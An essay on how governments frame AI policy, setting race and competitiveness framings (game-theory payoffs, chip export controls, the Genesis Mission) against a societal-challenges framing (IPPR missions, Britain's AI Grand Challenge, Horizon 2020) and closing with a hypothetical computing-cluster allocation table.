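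Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in a similar game one at a time, and stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing to reflect the risk of catastrophe. Each side still has an incentive to race, as long as being the only careful country is worse still. The incentive disappears only when they also lower the payoff for racing alone, on the grounds that a decisive lead is doubtful. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate can share safety research. So warnings about the dangers of a race may not be enough to stop one. Even if leaders thought a joint race would probably kill everyone, and so would rather hold back alone than join in, each might still gamble that the other would hold back first.

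An agreement could lower the reward for rushing alone by penalising it. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of 3 would reduce the expected reward from 4 to 2.5. Verification can also help without a penalty if it is quick. Suppose B discovers A's cheating a quarter of the way through and starts rushing too. A then gets 4 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, averaging 2.5. B averages 1.75 instead of 1, so trusting A is also less risky.

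That calculation assumes that the benefits of rushing arrive gradually. If a short lead is decisive, A may have won before B can respond, and late detection is worthless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to react to small violations. They note that large computing clusters are fairly easy to monitor, but better algorithms may eventually make them unnecessary. Inspections could also reveal secrets to the other side.

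### What governments have done with the argument

Race talk can support regulation as well as deregulation. In 2018 the Commission claimed that Europe's ethical and legal framework was a competitive advantage. American export controls are a clearer example. From 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials feared that China might reach AGI first. These controls are heavy rules on American companies, and race talk helped to justify them.

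The Trump administration has used the same race language to support a different policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that the administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. It later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". On that definition, selling chips to China can count as progress. People who agree that there is a race can therefore disagree on a question as basic as whether to sell chips to China.

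In the United States, the race argument has mostly been used by people who want fewer rules, though not always successfully. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would lose to China without the ban. The House of Representatives passed it, but it never became law.

The EU's record is also mixed. In July 2026 it amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The law also banned apps that create fake nude images of people. One would expect a government worried about competitors to delay costly duties, but the ban is harder to explain that way. It suggests lawmakers can ease one burden on industry while adding another where the harm is obvious.

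Some of the strongest recent calls for restraint have come from people at the companies said to be racing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He still opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

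People who understood that they were in a prisoner's dilemma might behave this way. A company that slows down alone loses customers, so its chief executive asks for a rule that slows everyone. But established companies may also like rules that newcomers can't afford, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Both explanations could be true. The September call did not move President Trump, and Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

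National rules would not resolve the problem of China, but the American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control".

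Talks like these can make each side more confident that the other will be careful, which helps in a stag hunt. They help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country gains by rushing even if it fully trusts its rival. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement after the meeting, so inspectors would have no written commitment to check.

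## The societal challenges frame and the governance it supports

People who see AI as a race start with the technology and worry about who is ahead. Officials who start with a public problem may find that AI is only one of several things that could help, and may not need an AI strategy at all. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, an earlier article on the same 49 documents, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues point out that governments could have covered AI in their health and climate change policies. Separate AI strategies gave the impression that governments were promoting a technology and would find uses for it later.

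If the challenge were type 2 diabetes, someone would have to decide that it deserves money ahead of, say, dementia, and computer scientists have no special qualification for that decision. The health ministry would then fund work on diabetes and buy whatever reduced the number of new cases, whether that was software or cheaper vegetables. Patients and nurses would have a say because they know things that developers don't, such as why people stop using an app after two weeks. Evaluators would count harms too, so a program that gave worse advice to people with poor English would score lower. If a Korean hospital had a better program, the ministry would try to get it.

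### Steering AI towards public value

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, has developed a detailed version of this approach. In *The new politics of AI*, Jung (2025) contrasts three kinds of AI policy. "Accelerationism" aims to increase the use of AI, with little regard for what it is used for, while "safety-ism" aims to avoid specific risks. "Directionism", which Jung thinks governments have neglected, uses grants, public purchasing and other incentives to steer AI towards solving social problems.

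His main tool is the mission, a public goal with a numerical target and a deadline. Officials divide it into smaller targets, look for problems where AI could help, and adjust as they learn. One of his examples is ten more years of healthy life by 2035. This looks very optimistic, because he also notes that progress on healthy lifespans has stalled since about 2000. An earlier EU partnership on ageing aimed to add two years by 2020.

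Jung recommends missions for only some uses of AI. He would leave customer service bots and AI in finance to existing rules and regulators. For AI companions, where it isn't yet clear what society should want, he recommends slower adoption, trials and close monitoring.

Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, report that 85% of AI applications are for general process improvements and only 15% for specific problems in specific sectors. That split is weak evidence that the market neglects public needs, because general software can also help a hospital with its paperwork. They offer stronger evidence from health, where AI companies concentrate on clinical uses and few work on prevention. Hospitals will pay for software that reads scans, but it is harder to find a customer for software that prevents illness.

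Powell and Jung propose placing engineers inside schools, hospitals and local councils to find out what staff need. Governments would also pay for outcomes, such as fewer hospital admissions, rather than software licences. These contracts would need careful wording, since a hospital can also cut admissions by turning sick people away. Finally, governments could create markets through regulation. Britain already requires a rising share of new cars to be zero-emission, and Powell and Jung suggest a similar rule for data centres that use AI to move electricity demand away from peak hours.

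Powell and Jung accept that Europe also needs a larger AI sector, but they complain that governments measure success by investment and growth and treat public uses as case studies. The small projects they mention include one that converts text to British spelling.

### A technological fix with better aims?

Ulnicane's criticism of technological fixes could apply to these proposals too, since a mission for AI in health is still a plan to use AI. IPPR partly concedes the point. Jung writes that better AI alone will often not be enough and that prevention also needs, for example, community health centres. Powell and Jung warn that health services already fail to reach disadvantaged people and that adding AI to them would widen the gap.

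This answer is good in principle, but whether it works in practice depends on who holds the budget. An official with money for diabetes can spend it on nurses if they would do more good than AI, but an official with money for "AI in health" can't. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warns that without a clear public-interest vision, Europe's public money for AI could mainly benefit the companies that already dominate the field, and could also go to surveillance and other technologies promoted as solutions to complex problems.

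### Whose challenge?

*What's wrong with global challenges?* (Ludwig, Blok and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of using the language of challenges. In a "negotiation strategy", people with different interests work out what the problem is and what to do about it. In a "solution strategy", a powerful organisation names a problem and presents what it already does as the answer. For example, scientists can solve the technical problem of engineering a pesticide-resistant seed, but whether farmers should use such seeds is a wicked problem, and talking only about the engineering leaves it out.

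To see which strategy was more common, they studied Wageningen, a Dutch university that specialises in food and agriculture. In its annual reports and strategic plans they found 129 references to who would tackle global challenges. Of these, 122 were to universities, government or business, three were to NGOs and three to citizens or local groups. This somewhat exaggerates the first three groups' share, because 95 of the references were to the university itself, its researchers or its students, which one expects in a university's annual report. But 27 of the other 34 were also to universities, government or business.

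Ludwig and colleagues found a similar pattern in Dutch national policy. The government's "Top Sectors" policy originally favoured nine areas in which the Netherlands was already strong, including food, energy and water. A later government report, "Global challenges, Dutch solutions", presented the same sectors as helping to solve global challenges. They chose Wageningen and the Netherlands because both stand out for this kind of language, so the results are weak evidence of how common relabelling is elsewhere.

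Spending that a government has only relabelled to fit a new goal can still do some good. For example, another country may need Dutch flood engineers. One could check whether the government has changed its policy by looking for projects that lost funding because they did nothing for the new goal.

Industry can also take over forums that are supposed to represent everyone. Ulnicane and colleagues give the example of the European Commission's expert group on AI. The Commission chose the group's 52 members through an open process, but industry representatives largely dominated it, and critics dismissed its ethics guidelines as "ethics washing", a way to delay binding rules. Jung recommends citizens' assemblies, polling and user feedback, which companies would probably find harder to dominate. Ludwig and colleagues warn that consultation can be merely symbolic, and that an urgent problem may not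 allow time for real negotiation. They add that skipping negotiation tends to favour those who are already powerful.

None of this gives a neutral answer to whose challenge counts. The competitiveness frame doesn't either, since growth is also a chosen goal, but the societal challenges frame at least makes it easier to see that someone is choosing.

### Discoveries nobody planned

Requiring scientists to promise progress on a problem such as diabetes may keep them from trying unusual experiments that would have led to other discoveries. Jakob Edler, an innovation policy researcher, makes a similar argument in Kallerud's *EU research and innovation policy deserves more credit than it gets*, an interview with him and his colleague Stefan Kuhlmann. Edler supports challenge-led policy, but he thinks that demanding impact often makes research conservative, because people choose small, fairly certain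 results over radical ones. British universities have to document their impact for a national assessment, and he says this makes researchers less willing to work with outside groups when they don't expect results that would count toward it.

One reply is to keep separate money for research that scientists choose themselves. Edler calls the European Research Council, which funds such research, the most important innovation in European research policy in 40 years. The objection is therefore strong against putting the whole research budget into missions, but much weaker against a programme like Horizon 2020, where challenges were one of three priorities. It also applies to the competitiveness frame, since a finance ministry that wants growth by 2030 will not be patient with unusual experiments either.

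### What governments would have to do

Jung's model for a mission is the Apollo programme. In *The challenge of addressing Grand Challenges*, a think piece on Horizon 2020, Kuhlmann and Rip (2014) consider Apollo and the Manhattan Project the wrong models. Those projects were technically hard, but everyone could tell whether they had succeeded. Grand Challenges are "open-ended missions", in which people disagree about what would count as success and the goal changes as the work goes on.

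They recommend "tentative governance", meaning provisional measures that officials can test, revise and reverse. Applied to AI, this might mean a two-year trial of a diagnostic program in ten hospitals, with a date for deciding whether to stop. Governments would also practise "directed facilitation", pursuing their own priorities while creating places where companies, charities, researchers and citizens can work out a response together. Agencies that now judge research proposals might have to manage such joint efforts, which would require new skills.

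Kuhlmann and Rip are more cautious than IPPR about procurement. A contract has to specify what the supplier will deliver, but for a Grand Challenge nobody may know that yet. They suggest that governments could instead specify a function, such as keeping frail people safe at home, and let suppliers propose how to achieve it. Regulators can do something similar, as California did when it set standards for cleaner car exhausts without telling manufacturers how to meet them. However, Kuhlmann and Rip doubt that such rules are effective without wider social pressure.

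Their advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because a parliament can't easily tell learning from failure if officials may revise the goal along the way. Governments may also lack the skills to follow it. Powell and Jung think the necessary capacities exist in "embryonic form" in the G7 economies, but they admit that few officials can yet buy new technology based on outcomes.

### Britain's AI Grand Challenge

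Britain called AI itself a Grand Challenge. When the government launched its Industrial Strategy in November 2017, Flood (2017), in *Government's Industrial Strategy's launched today*, described the challenges as sectors in which the government thought the country could lead the world. The UK government's *The Grand Challenges* lists four: AI and data, an ageing society, clean growth and the future of mobility. Ageing is a public problem of the kind the Lund Declaration meant, but AI is a technology. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, a 2018 agreement with industry, says of the challenges that "the UK can lead the world for years to come". This use of "challenge" is closer to the sporting sense that Kaldewey describes.

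Edler distinguishes between giving direction to a technology and giving direction to a challenge, where the challenge is the goal and technologies are the means. By that standard the British label confused the two, but a programme with the wrong label can still fund work on a public problem. The AI challenge had a mission to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030. Finland Abroad's *UK aims to become a global leader in AI technologies* reports that the mission had £210 million, and that better use of AI and data could mean early diagnosis for over 50,000 more cancer patients a year within 15 years.

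The Sector Deal offered up to £950 million in support for AI, of which up to £342 million came from existing budgets. To its credit, the government published the split. It later withdrew the Grand Challenges paper when it replaced the Industrial Strategy with a "Plan for Growth", well before the mission's deadline.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens with "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort required to the Manhattan Project. A paragraph later, Trump promises to solve "the most challenging problems of this century". The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) also presents the mission as a way to strengthen "global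 competitiveness".

The order requires the department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges "of national importance". The list had to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. These are mostly technologies and industries, and they do not include disease or climate change, although biotechnology and fusion could help with both.

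Under the order, officials choose the challenges, with no role for patients or the public. Outside partners can join, under arrangements that should "maximize public benefit", but users must pass strict vetting. The president's science adviser should look for chances to collaborate internationally "to the extent appropriate". The department's annual report must cover scientific advances, publications, prototypes and partnerships, but need not cover harms or whether any of the problems has become less serious.

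The Genesis Mission is therefore mostly a competitiveness policy that uses the language of challenges. Kuhlmann and Rip might still like the requirement that the secretary revise the list every year. The mission's results could also help people abroad, whatever Trump's motives were. A better fusion reactor would be just as useful in India, if American patent and export rules let Indian engineers build it.

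### When AI is the problem

AI can be a tool for dealing with problems that would exist without it, but it can also cause problems, for example if it helps terrorists make a biological weapon or if a company loses control of a powerful system. Politicians can call both kinds of problem "global challenges", but the two need different policies. If AI is the tool, officials should fund it where it works and drop it where something else works better. They can measure success directly, for example by counting the patients who recover. If AI is the source of the danger, more of it may make matters worse. The remedies are then testing, limits and sometimes delay, and success is hard to measure because it consists of disasters that don't happen.

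Jung's separation of directionism from safety-ism makes the same distinction. A government needs both, sometimes for the same product, since a model that designs proteins for vaccines might also help someone design a toxin. Powell and Jung argue that people will accept AI's risks only if they can see what it is for. That may be good political advice, but using AI well in hospitals doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

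People who call AI risk a shared challenge treat it much as the Lund participants treated climate change, as a problem no country can deal with alone. Foreign partners are helpful in curing a disease, but they are necessary for managing AI risk because a dangerous system can do damage far from the country that built it.

But a shared danger doesn't give countries a shared incentive, as the two-country example shows. Countries may also disagree about what the danger is. A government with large AI companies might worry most about terrorists, while one without any might worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Settling these disagreements takes time, so the conflict between urgency and participation that Ludwig and colleagues describe arises here too.

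### One computing cluster, two frames

The table uses a hypothetical example in which a government has paid for a large cluster of AI chips and must decide how to run it.

| | Competitiveness frame | Societal challenges frame |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Strong domestic AI companies | Progress on chosen problems, such as antibiotic resistance |
| Access | Start-ups and laboratories with the best commercial prospects | Teams working on those problems, including hospitals and charities |
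| Conditions | Keep jobs and patents in the country | Share results, involve affected groups and report harms |
| Measure of success | Investment, revenue and rank against other countries | Fewer deaths from resistant infections, less any harm done |
| Foreign partners | Only if they bring money or skills and don't help a rival | Welcome if they help with the problem |

In the race frame, the left-hand column would be stricter. Speed would count for more, and the government would probably exclude researchers from rival countries. Under either frame, the government should check whether a project could help someone build a weapon. A government that welcomes foreign partners doesn't have to give them access to the most dangerous models.

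The choice of frame matters mainly when the cluster is full, because until then the manager can approve nearly every request. Suppose a start-up with a promising AI sales assistant and a hospital group looking for new antibiotics both want the same thousand chips in March. The start-up might create 200 jobs, and the hospital group might find nothing. The manager could reserve half the hours for each purpose, much as the EU set separate priorities in Horizon 2020, but someone would still have to justify an even split.
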